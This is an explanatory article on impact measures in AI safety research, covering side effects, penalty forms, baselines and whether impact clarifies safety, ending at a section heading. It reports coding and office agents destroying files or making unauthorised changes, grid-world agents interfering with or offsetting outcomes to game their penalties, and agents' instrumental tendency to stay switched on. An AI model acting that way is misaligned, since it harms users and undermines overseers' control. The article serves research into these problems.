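# Measuring an Agent's Impact as a Way to Clarify What Safety Means

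## Safety, side effects and the parts of an impact measure

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much difference an artificial agent makes to its surroundings. AI safety researchers took up such rules in the mid-2010s as a way to keep a capable agent from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. Subtracting the number from the agent's score favors plans that do the same job while changing less. Some of these researchers also hope that a good measure would clarify what people mean when they call an agent safe. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a difference, because every action changes something and hardly any of those changes matter to anyone.

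### Agents and reward functions

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The agent is the program, or the robot running it, that chooses the actions. At each time step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. The reward function gives a number to each action in each state. This defines the task, since the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

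Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, model this as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, r, p, γ). S is the set of states, A the set of actions, r the reward function, p the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They also assume that A includes a null action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that time step.

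Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room with two vases in it. The short path takes four steps and runs through the first vase, which would break. The long path takes six steps and goes around it. The second vase stands on the windowsill, away from both paths. The reward function gives 10 points for delivering the box and subtracts 1 point per step (ignoring γ). The short path earns 6 points and the long path earns 4, so the robot takes the short path and breaks the first vase.

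The robot is working correctly. Its reward function doesn't include the vase, so a broken vase and a whole one score the same, and breaking it saves two steps. The example adapts one from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which stresses that even a tiny advantage for the task can be enough to cause a major disruption. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and the designer would have to think of every such possibility in advance.

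Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the general pattern. A system that optimises over n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often push the remaining n − k to extreme values. If people care about one of these, the solution that scores best on the objective may be terrible for them.

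This problem gets worse as agents become more capable, because a more powerful agent has more ways of reaching the same goal. A weak spam filter can do little except sort mail. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that for a very powerful system, "filter spam" is compatible with shutting down the internet, and "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing the patient and all her cells.

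### What counts as a side effect

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as "a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective". The broken vase is a side effect because the robot could have gone round it. When a cooking robot makes an omelette, the broken eggs are not a side effect, because the task requires breaking them. Whether a disruption is a side effect therefore depends on the task, and broken eggs would count as one if the robot's job were to fetch a pan.

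This definition doesn't consider whether anyone minds the side effect. Amodei and colleagues grant that there is no need to avoid a side effect everybody likes, and they treat side effects as a stand-in for harm to other people's interests, which is what really matters. They still expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of a room or a society partly reflects what people wanted, such as where someone chose to put a vase, and a disruption tends to move it away from that state.

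The word "unnecessary" is also hard to apply to effects that follow from the task. Taylor and colleagues imagine asking an AI system to build a house for a homeless family. The system should not strip the neighbours' houses for materials, but it should let the family move in and do better in life as a result, even though the house can be built without anyone living in it. A useful measure would have to penalise the first effect and not the second, although the two do not obviously differ in size.

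Real AI agents cause side effects too, not just the imaginary robots used as examples. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can run commands on a computer. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another, renumbers the lines, and does not append the same material again on a second run. An agent met the last requirement by emptying the source file. Across 150 such tasks, the agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without causing the particular harm that the test looked for. The 37% does not estimate how often agents avoid harm in everyday work, because the benchmark includes only tasks that some earlier agent had completed while causing the harm.

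*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses tasks somewhat closer to office routine, though they also contain traps. Eleven language models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs the agent made a change that the user had not authorised. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding "the" email when two fit the description. For such requests, the scoring counts any change made before asking a clarifying question as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

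Both benchmarks need a separate specification for each task. The first uses a test for one designated harm, and the second uses a set of permitted changes. This works for evaluations where somebody knows the tasks beforehand. An impact measure is an attempt to avoid writing a specification for every task.

### The general form

Armstrong and Levinstein give the agent a combined score to maximise:

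U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task itself, R is a penalty that grows with the agent's impact, and μ is the penalty weight, which sets how heavily impact counts against success. The agent picks the plan that maximizes U, which equals u − μR. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound that is fairly easy to get close to, and R to have no upper bound. Otherwise an agent could accept an enormous impact in exchange for an even greater success.

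In the two-vase room, let R be a crude count of the objects that end up in a different state than if the robot had stood still. A moved box and a broken vase each count as 1.

| Plan | u | R | U if μ = 1 | U if μ = 2.5 | U if μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| Long path | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the long path only when the weight on impact is between 2 and 4. At lower weights it breaks the vase, and at higher weights it stays still because even moving the box it was told to carry counts as impact. Finding a suitable weight in practice is a separate problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that the system adjusts while it runs.

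Krakovna and colleagues apply the same form at each time step. The agent receives r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}), where β weights the penalty as μ does, s′ is the state chosen for comparison, and d measures how far the actual state is from it. They prefer a penalty to a flat prohibition because a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable would forbid breaking eggs for an omelette, however high the reward for cooking. A penalty can outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase and still be outweighed by the large gain from making the omelette.

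This is a neat way to separate intended effects from side effects, but it weighs an effect's reward against its penalty, whereas Krakovna's definition depends on whether the effect is necessary. If the detour in the two-vase room is lengthened to eight steps, the long path earns only 2. Breaking the vase is still a side effect, because the robot can still go round it. But the long path now beats standing still only if μ is below 2, and beats the short path only if μ is above 4, so no value of μ makes the robot bring the box across with the vase intact. The fault in this case lies with R, which penalizes moving the box as much as breaking the vase.

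### Baseline, deviation measure, model

Krakovna and colleagues split the choice of R into two parts, a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature similarly, as choosing a baseline, often the case in which the agent takes no action, and penalising departures from it. In *Low-impact agency* (2023), Naiff and Goel add a third component, the model the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. They call the second component the "impact measure", but Krakovna and colleagues' name for it, "deviation measure", leaves "impact measure" free to refer to the whole rule.

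The baseline is the state or course of events with which the agent's results are compared. It might be the room as the robot found it, or the room as it would have become if the robot had taken the null action throughout. These baselines can give different results when something other than the robot changes the room. Suppose a gust of wind knocks the second vase off the windowsill while the robot is walking. The broken vase raises R under the first baseline, because it was intact at the start, but not under the second, because the wind would have broken it even if the robot had stood still.

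The next part is the deviation measure, a rule for measuring how far the actual world is from the baseline. Counting vases is one such rule, but it works only because somebody decided beforehand that vases matter. Counting displaced atoms requires no such decision, but it makes every step across the floor a large event. Some rules also don't distinguish small effects from large ones. Krakovna and colleagues show that if the penalty depends only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, breaking one vase incurs the maximum penalty, the same as breaking a hundred. A robot that had broken one vase would then have no reason to avoid breaking another.

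The agent also needs a model because it has to estimate R before it acts. If the robot's model does not include the fact that vases shatter, the robot will predict that the short path only moves a box, and even a good baseline and deviation measure will not protect the vase. Prediction also matters for deciding which effects to count. Naiff and Goel observe that lifting a finger now may, through its effect on the weather, delay a conception by seconds, so that a genetically different person is born and later history changes greatly. Nobody wants a robot to stop acting because of such effects. An impact measure should count effects that somebody could at least partly foresee, and what is foreseeable depends on a particular model, with its gaps. When Naiff and Goel surveyed the field in 2023, they found little work on this third component, though they considered it as important as the other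 two.

### Where the idea came from

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first worked on the idea under the name "reduced impact" in posts on the forum LessWrong, including *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. His paper with Benjamin Levinstein is dated 2015, and Taylor and colleagues were already discussing it in 2016. In a short forum notice, *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, Armstrong (2017) later linked to it as a write-up of the various ideas. Armstrong and Levinstein object to adding safety clauses to a goal one at a time ("and don't kill anyone", then "and don't imprison people"), since the list has to grow with the agent's power. They propose instead comparing the world with the AI to the world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on, and keeping the two close.

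Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, set out the same hope on an undated reference page, *low impact*. He illustrated the failure with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron with as few side effects as it could. Yudkowsky suspected that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core, unlike a list of bad effects. He also wrote that critics had mostly refuted Armstrong's early suggestions, but he considered this progress over staring blankly at the problem.

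In 2016 the topic reached a wider machine-learning readership. Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed side effects first among five practical research problems and proposed an "impact regularizer", an extra term in the objective that discourages change. The same year, Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included impact measures among eight research topics. The best-known later proposals, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, measure how an agent's action changes its future options.

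Amodei and colleagues had left open whether people should define the extra term or let an agent learn it from many tasks, reasoning that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Yudkowsky and a critic disagreed on this question in the comments on *Low impact*, the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's page. The critic wanted to train the agent to predict which changes a person would call problematic, and argued that the agent would learn the concept of "big change" if it was useful for that prediction. Yudkowsky worried that a concept learned from labelled examples would fail in some strange case once the agent had new options, and he wanted people to understand explicitly what "low impact" meant before they relied on it.

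## The argument that measuring impact would make safety clearer

Yudkowsky's wish to understand "low impact" before anyone relied on it belongs to a longer argument about safety. Its supporters have mostly given it in pieces, but put together it runs roughly as follows:

1. A capable agent with an incomplete reward function can do serious harm in ways that nobody listed beforehand.
2. Doing serious harm means changing the world a great deal.
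3. People can define the size of a change without first listing which changes are good and which are bad.
4. So a measure of impact would give an exact meaning to part of what people mean by "safe": the agent makes no large change that its task did not require.
5. Designers can build even a very capable agent so that it keeps its measured impact low.
6. So a measure of impact would give people stronger grounds for trusting the agent.

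The argument's conclusions are steps 4 and 6. Step 4 is that measuring impact would bring clarity, meaning a sharper concept of safety. Step 6 is that it would bring assurance, meaning justified confidence that an agent will not do serious harm. Step 6 depends on all the earlier steps, including step 5.

Taylor and colleagues wanted both clarity and assurance. For clarity, they wanted "a quantitative understanding" of how to limit side effects in general. For assurance, they wanted guarantees that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, and they considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system had failed to think of some strategy. Seven years later, Naiff and Goel still left it to future research to ensure that low impact would be useful for safety.

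A clear definition of impact might not be enough to assure safety. Researchers could find the right definition and still have no way to calculate impact for a real city, or no training method that reliably produces an agent that keeps impact low. Computer science has a well-known example of an exact definition that cannot always be checked. A program halts if it eventually stops running, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell for every program whether it halts.

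People could also be confident that a system is safe without understanding what safety means. For example, nobody has to define safety to be confident that a robot with its battery removed will not break any vases. Yudkowsky mentioned that people might also succeed in training an AI system to make low-impact plans without ever finding out what the definition of low impact was, a possibility he found nerve-racking.

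### Why impact might be simpler than harm

Step 3 is the most ambitious premise, and Yudkowsky's hope of a simple core is the main reason anyone has given for believing it. He pictured the world as a very large set of variables, such as the position of a vase or the temperature of a room. To tell an agent which variables it must not disturb, designers have to say what matters to people, and he thought a complete description of what matters would be extremely long and full of boundaries that follow no general rule.

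The instruction "disturb fewer variables" covers the vase even if no one has mentioned vases. If that instruction has a short, exact form, a manageable amount of training might be enough to teach it. People could also check that form for gaps, which would be hard to do with thousands of prohibitions. Yudkowsky did not claim to have found such a form. Researchers still dispute whether anyone can define impact without judging what is good or bad for someone, and if no one can, step 3 fails in its present form.

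### Four uses for a measure

Matthew Barnett, who has written on aligning AI systems with people's intentions, suspected that some critics were faulting impact measures for failing at something their supporters never meant them to do. He distinguished four uses for these measures.

One use of an impact measure is as a regularizer, a term added to a machine learning model's training objective to reduce overfitting to limited data. Ridge regression, for example, penalises large parameters, which amounts to assuming that they are probably small unless there is strong evidence otherwise. An AI system still learning what people want could similarly be penalised for large changes to the world, with the penalty shrinking as it gathered evidence. In Barnett's toy scenario, the system starts with laundry and dishes, and only much later has it learned enough to run a company. He did not expect the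 future to go like this, but he found the scenario a useful starting point.

Developers could also use an impact measure as a safety protocol during training and testing. Training searches through a huge number of possible models and may produce one with a goal that nobody intended. A penalty on impact would limit the damage such a model could do before anyone noticed the goal. Developers would then drop the penalty for the finished system. Barnett admitted that he found it hard to imagine exactly how this would work, since developers would have to constrain the search tightly enough to write a penalty into whatever goal it produced.

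People argue most often about using an impact measure as an influence-limiter, a permanent restriction on a system with a narrow job, such as an oracle that only answers questions. A good measure could distinguish giving someone a true and important answer from steering the world by choosing which answers to give. Barnett traced to this use the common complaint that impact measures have to leave an agent useful as well as safe. He also worried that even a low-impact system that did its job might lose out to competitors that had no penalty.

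These uses all apply a penalty to an actual agent, so they depend on step 5. Barnett's remaining use, deconfusion, needs only step 4.

### Deconfusion

The word "deconfusion" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, explains it as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly "spouting nonsense" by accident. His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this too. By twenty he was no longer confused, although he was a worse mathematician than they were, because later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor had worked out coherent concepts that he could learn.

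Soares also points to Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but could convey it only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put it into three lines of mathematics that other people could build on. On this view, a good concept is valuable largely because researchers can communicate it accurately to one another.

Soares says this kind of work is meant to let future developers understand the problem properly, and that it doesn't directly tell anyone how to build a well-aligned system. He also concedes that the evidence of progress so far is mostly abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. This is a weakness, because a person can feel less confused and still be wrong. The historical examples don't settle the matter either, because Soares chose concepts that turned out to work, and plenty of other attempts to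 formalize an intuition must have failed.

Barnett applied the idea to impact, which is close to several other concepts, including mild optimization (pursuing a goal without trying too hard) and corrigibility (letting people correct the agent or switch it off). He thought drawing clear boundaries between these concepts would help researchers even if nobody used an impact measure in practice.

The Sorcerer's Apprentice's cauldron illustrates what such boundaries would do. A mild optimizer would stop once the cauldron was full enough, a low-impact agent would avoid flooding the workshop, and a corrigible one would stop when the apprentice told it to. Taylor and colleagues give cases where an agent has one of these properties without another. An agent that accepts the first plan with a 99.9% chance of making 1,234,567 paper clips may happen to consider "make as many as physically possible" first,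 so settling for a good enough plan does not ensure low impact. An agent with a penalty on side effects may also fail to be mild, because it may use every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it.

Barnett compared this with work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classified the ways this can happen. Suppose a school hires the teachers whose pupils got the highest marks. Some were lucky with their classes, and others had coached their pupils on leaked questions. Several more years of results would show which teachers had been lucky, but would not solve the problem of leaked questions. The classification would be useful even without a remedy, because it shows that the two problems need different ones.

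"Impact" has at least two meanings. It can mean the distance between two descriptions of the world, or a change in what someone is able to achieve, which is the idea behind attainable utility. If a traveller drops her only car key down a drain, only a few grams of metal have moved, but she cannot get home. A gale that rearranges the leaves in a park moves far more matter without affecting what she can do. Barnett thought that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes the loss of humanity's potential, might rest on the second meaning.

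He doubted that the vocabulary of impact would ever become as standard as "loss function". But the idea is simple enough that he expected people to reinvent it several times as AI systems became more powerful, and he preferred that they find a version someone had already examined carefully.

### What is unclear about safety now

A more precise concept of safety is only worth having if the current one is imprecise, and *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives reasons to think it is. The paper borrows the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual widening of words connected with harm. In the 1970s "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, aimed at someone with less power. People later applied the word to milder acts, such as unrepeated ones (which Haslam calls vertical creep), and to new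 kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online (horizontal creep).

Fearnley and Habli start from a definition common in safety engineering, that a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the harms are those to human health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli find that in discussions of AI, "safety" has spread horizontally to biased decisions, damage to democracy and human extinction, and vertically from death, injury and trauma down to low mood and overdependence on a chatbot. Their examples from policy documents and research papers show that people use the word in all these ways, but not how often.

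Fearnley and Habli do not decide whether the change is good or bad overall. One benefit is that developers now have more reason to specify which harms they mean when they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But they also quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration of the 2023 AI summit stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

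An impact measure would clear up less of this than step 4 suggests. It could help with severity, because it assigns a size to an effect, but it does not measure likelihood or acceptability. Fearnley and Habli describe acceptability as a value judgement that varies between industries. The measure also does not settle which kinds of harm the word "safety" covers. For example, a hiring program might turn down women slightly more often than the managers it replaced. Its effect on any one firm may be small, and everyone could agree on the exact figure while still disagreeing about whether this is a safety problem.

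"Agent" also has no settled meaning. Bent argues in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that the word has long meant different things in different subfields and that language models have made this worse. She proposes minimum requirements for calling something an agent. An exact definition of "safe agent" would therefore have to settle the meaning of both words.

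### Grading agents by degrees

Some researchers measure the properties that make a system more or less risky, without changing the definition of safety. In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) measure capability, generality and control. They use a grid on which an agent has a fixed number of steps to reach a goal square. Some other squares are pits, and an agent that enters one stays there until the attempt ends.

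The difficulty of a layout is 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random would reach the goal. Plotting an agent's success rate against difficulty gives a curve. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality is roughly how steeply it falls. For the same area, a steep fall means that the agent succeeds at nearly everything up to a certain difficulty, while a gentle slope means that it also fails at some easy layouts. Control in a single layout is

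c = H_max − H

where H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the squares that the agent visits and H_max is the highest value this could have. An agent's overall control is the average of c over the layouts where it succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some chosen δ. Risk is the probability of falling into a pit.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo claim that more control leads to less risk, reasoning that an agent which rarely strays from a successful path will rarely stray into a pit. They did not test this experimentally, and it does not hold for every pair of agents. For example, one agent might always head straight for the goal and ignore pits, while another makes long, unpredictable detours but avoids every pit and still arrives in time. The straight-line agent has more control, because the average leaves out the layouts where it fails. It also has more risk, because it falls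 in whenever a pit lies on its path. Although the claim fails in this case, the definitions are exact enough for anyone to find the problem, which supports the argument that measuring impact makes safety clearer.

They also use "control" to mean power over the environment, and warn that too much of it restricts the freedom of other agents. This sense is closer to impact, but the formula does not capture it, so a system that took over the whole grid in a perfectly predictable way would score well.

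In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents on efficacy, which is closer to impact. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the physical world only through people, as when a medical program suggests a diagnosis to a doctor.

| What the agent can do | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
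|---|---|---|---|
| Observe only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |
| Make small, local changes | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Make substantial, lasting changes | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Reshape most of the environment | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 an E.2 and a Waymo self-driving car an E.4. The Go-playing program AlphaGo gets an E.1, since the rules limit what it can do. Someone who thought that beating the best human players amounted to controlling the board could use the same table to give it an E.3, so the grades leave room for disagreement about what counts as a large change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest one way to quantify the grades, using empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. It runs from 0 to 1, and they divide it at 0.33 and 0.67 without explaining why.

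Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a "loose proxy" for an agent's causal power and intend the grades as a rough guide to how much oversight a system needs. An impact measure has a different purpose. The grade describes what an agent could do in a given setting, so a self-driving car waiting at a red light is still an E.4. A robot's grade would not help it choose between a path through the vase and a path around it.

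### Whether low impact is necessary or sufficient

Step 4 is less useful if "low impact" and "safe" apply to different agents, and cases where they do are fairly easy to find. Suppose a cancer kills 1,000 people a year in some country, and let R be the size of the change an AI system makes to the number of deaths that year. A system that supplies a complete cure has R = 1,000, and a system that fatally poisons one patient has R = 1. Any limit on R that permits the cure also permits fatally poisoning as many as 1,000 patients.

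Most people would call the cure safe if it worked and had no bad effects, so low impact is not necessary for safety. A defender can answer that step 4 counts only changes that the task did not require, so R excludes the prevented deaths. But the survivors will go on to work, vote, have children and draw pensions, and curing them did not strictly require any of that. Taylor and colleagues expect intended consequences to be especially hard to separate from side effects when the goal is large, such as curing cancer.

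Yudkowsky considered two ways to handle this. People could approve a short list of welcome consequences in advance, such as patients noticing that they feel better, and have the agent minimize everything else. Or the measure could rank a plan's consequences by size, so that the operators see all the large ones before the agent acts. A large impact would then only be a reason to ask the operators, who would find the cure at the top of the list and approve it.

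The poisoning is harder to deal with because it is an unwanted effect that really is small compared with everything else that happens in a country. It might count for more under a different deviation measure. If impact means a change in what people can achieve, for example, the victim has lost everything. But the penalty will be large only if the measure gives one person's loss a lot of weight, and whoever sets that weight is making a judgement about what matters.

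Burden and Hernández-Orallo point out that a very incompetent system can be dangerous because it does not carry out its duties. If a hospital robot stands still when it should be bringing insulin, the patient may die, but the robot's impact is exactly zero if the baseline is the robot taking the null action.

Supporters of impact measures can reply that they were always mainly worried about catastrophes. Step 2 is much more plausible if "serious harm" means something like the death of millions, which is hard to bring about without changing the world a great deal. An agent with a low enough impact would then cause no catastrophe, provided the measure is right. This result is useful, but it concerns a narrower concept than safety, since an engineer using the definition that Fearnley and Habli start from would count a single poisoned patient as a safety failure.

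### Whether the concept deserves priority

Barnett raised another objection to his own case for deconfusion, which is that clear concepts are useful everywhere, so there is no particular reason to start with impact. He was wary of arguing in bad faith by promising that research on impact would clear up confusion about AI and then, when challenged, defending only the claim that research in general tends to do so.

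Barnett answered that impact measures direct attention to a specific problem, avoiding catastrophe, and that work on them had already made visible progress. The first point is reasonable, since the link between harm and impact is most reliable for catastrophes. The second is weaker. Progress shows that people can work productively on the concept, but the same may be true of corrigibility or mild optimization, which he did not compare with impact measures.

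Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, argued more strongly for giving priority to impact. He considered the gain in clarity a plain fact, though he relied partly on private information. According to Turner, the same concept can be used to define power and prove when and why some agents have more of it than others. He expected it to do the same for instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same means. For example, a robot that carries boxes and a system that looks for cancer drugs would both do better at their tasks by staying switched on, although nobody gave either of them that goal.

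This is better evidence than progress on impact measures alone, because a concept that explains something outside its original purpose is less likely to be arbitrary. Turner was still working out the proofs when he made the claim, and he later wrote a paper on why optimal agents tend to seek power. He accepted, with some qualifications, the criticism that a low-impact system could not do really ambitious things, but wrote that by then this had little to do with why the subject excited him.

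## Choosing the world to compare with

All four of Barnett's uses need a definition of impact, which in turn needs a baseline to compare with. A robot that leaves a broken vase has made a difference only if the vase would otherwise be whole. Naiff and Goel point out that the comparison requires different reasoning for past and future actions. People have to imagine how the room would look now if the robot had stood still when they judge a past action, but they have to predict what each option would cause when the robot is still considering what to do. Philosophers have argued about both kinds of reasoning for centuries, which Naiff and Goel take as a hint that choosing a baseline is harder than it seems.

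Most proposals use one of three baselines: the world as the agent found it, the world in which the agent never acted, or the world in which it stops acting now.

### The world as the agent found it

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which sets s′ in the penalty to s_0 at every step. It requires no prediction, and it works well in a room where nothing moves except the robot, because the robot must have caused any difference from the starting state, such as a broken vase.

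Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world, set in a restaurant, to show what goes wrong when things other than the agent move. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and if the dish reaches the end, a hungry person eats the sushi. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square unrelated to the sushi. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt.

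If the agent leaves the dish alone, the person eats it, and the penalty still goes up because the restaurant no longer has a dish it had at the start. If the agent knocks the dish off the belt, the dish still exists and the penalty is lower, so the agent deprives the person of lunch. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

Each agent received a score from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.8, because it mostly ignored the sushi. Agents that compared their remaining options with those in the starting state scored 0, so the penalty made them worse. Another penalty depended only on whether the agent could get back to the starting state. This was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence, and the agent did not interfere. Krakovna told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research,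 that this was an artefact of the grid world.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later turned interference into a formal test. They set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the part of its score that concerns impact. If π′ is the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere when some other policy π satisfies

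W_π(s_0) > W_π′(s_0)

where W is the expected total of the impact part of the score, with later steps counting for less. In other words, an agent without a job should have no reason to get up and take someone's sushi.

Their smallest example has two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves permanently from the first state to the second. The agent gets credit for being able to reach whichever state a future task might require. If γ is 0.9, it has an incentive to hold the world in the first state unless future tasks are at least ten times as likely to require the second. Rewarding an agent for keeping its options open therefore normally leads to interference.

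### The world in which the agent never acted

The obvious fix is to compare with the world as it would be now if the agent had taken the null action at every step. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for allowing it. In the 2020 experiments, an agent that estimated its future options with a neural network interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without this baseline and 0.05 times with it.

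Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact against a world in which nobody ever turned it on. They compare the probabilities of various futures given that the AI is on with their probabilities given that it is off. If the AI is certain to be turned on, the probabilities given that it is off are undefined, because they are conditional on an impossible event. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The designers can make ¬X as unlikely as they like, since the probabilities conditional on ¬X don't depend on how likely ¬X is.

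One complication with this device is that the designers would probably try again if the signal failed, so the AI would have to disregard their later attempts. News that a working AI existed might also change the world, whatever the AI did. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is running. Similarly, a world where a robot takes the null action differs from one without the robot, because people would still have to walk round it if it stood motionless in a corridor.

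Learning that the signal failed is also different from making it fail. Suppose the gas blocks the signal more often during thunderstorms. Then ¬X is evidence of a thunderstorm, and comparing the two sets of probabilities would count the better weather under X as part of the AI's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that a causal comparison may be preferable but use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity.

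Even a perfect version of this baseline has a flaw, which Krakovna and colleagues show with another conveyor belt. A vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points the first time it takes the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The agent should rescue the vase and then leave it alone.

In the baseline, however, the vase breaks. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for every step on which the vase differs from its state in the baseline. If the agent rescues the vase at step 3 and leaves it safe, the penalty applies for 18 steps and the agent earns 32. If it rescues the vase and then puts it straight back, the vase is broken in both worlds by step 6, so the penalty applies for only 3 steps and the agent earns 47. A heavier penalty does not help, because the total penalty for 3 steps is always smaller than for 18. Once the penalty exceeds about 16.7 points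 per step, the agent does best by never rescuing the vase.

This is called offsetting, and several agents in the experiment did it. Agents whose penalty ignored reversible changes and gains in options did not offset, because lifting a vase off a belt is reversible and they were not penalized for it.

Offsetting could do more harm over longer periods. Naiff and Goel warn that people may have made decisions that depend on what the agent did long ago. If a robot built a footbridge ten years ago and families have since moved to the far bank, removing it would bring the world closer to how it would have been without the robot, but it would cut those families off.

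### The world if the agent stops now

Turner and two colleagues removed the incentive to offset by changing when the two worlds diverge. Their stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had taken the null action instead of its most recent action, with all its earlier actions unchanged.

When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty once, in the same step as the reward. On the next step the safe vase is already part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The agent also has no reason to interfere with the sushi, because the person would still eat it if the agent stopped acting. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline performed well on both conveyor belts.

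The new difficulty is delayed effects. Suppose a robot drops a vase from the top of a tower. At the first step, the vase is just below the robot's hand instead of in it, which is a small difference. At the next step, the vase is falling in both worlds, since doing nothing will not catch it. By the time it hits the ground, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the robot receives no penalty for breaking it.

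To fix this, the agent has to use its model to simulate what would follow from both the actual state after its action and the baseline state if it did nothing more. The vase shatters in the first simulation and stays in the robot's hand in the second, so the penalty can apply as soon as the robot drops it.

The designer still has to decide how far ahead to look. Turner and his colleagues compared the two simulations at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and her colleagues average over all later steps, weighting the one k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks two steps after the drop, the steps in which it is broken carry 0.9², or 81%, of the total weight. If it breaks fifty steps after the drop, they carry about 0.5%, so very slow effects hardly count unless γ is close to 1.

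The simulations also assume that the agent never acts again. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a robot that jumps could not then prepare for its landing, so the simulation may predict damage that the robot would easily avoid. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

A more basic failure appears in an example from the 2020 paper. A robot has to go to the store, so it opens the front door. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. Suppose the penalty for the broken vase is 1 point:

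1. The robot opens the door. The simulation predicts that the wind will break the vase, so the robot pays 1 point immediately.
2. With the door open, a broken vase is what will happen if the robot does nothing. Walking away costs nothing more.
3. Closing the door would save the vase, but it would not refund the point and would take an extra step.

The robot leaves the door open. If the measure penalises every departure from the baseline, closing the door even adds a second penalty point, because it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. If the baseline is instead the world where the robot never acted, the vase is whole there, so the robot avoids the penalty by closing the door.

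This case changed Krakovna's mind about the stepwise baseline. Her earlier paper, with the conveyor belts, favoured it because it avoids both interference and offsetting. The 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the beginning of the episode, and on AXRP she said she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea.

### When doing nothing means a crash

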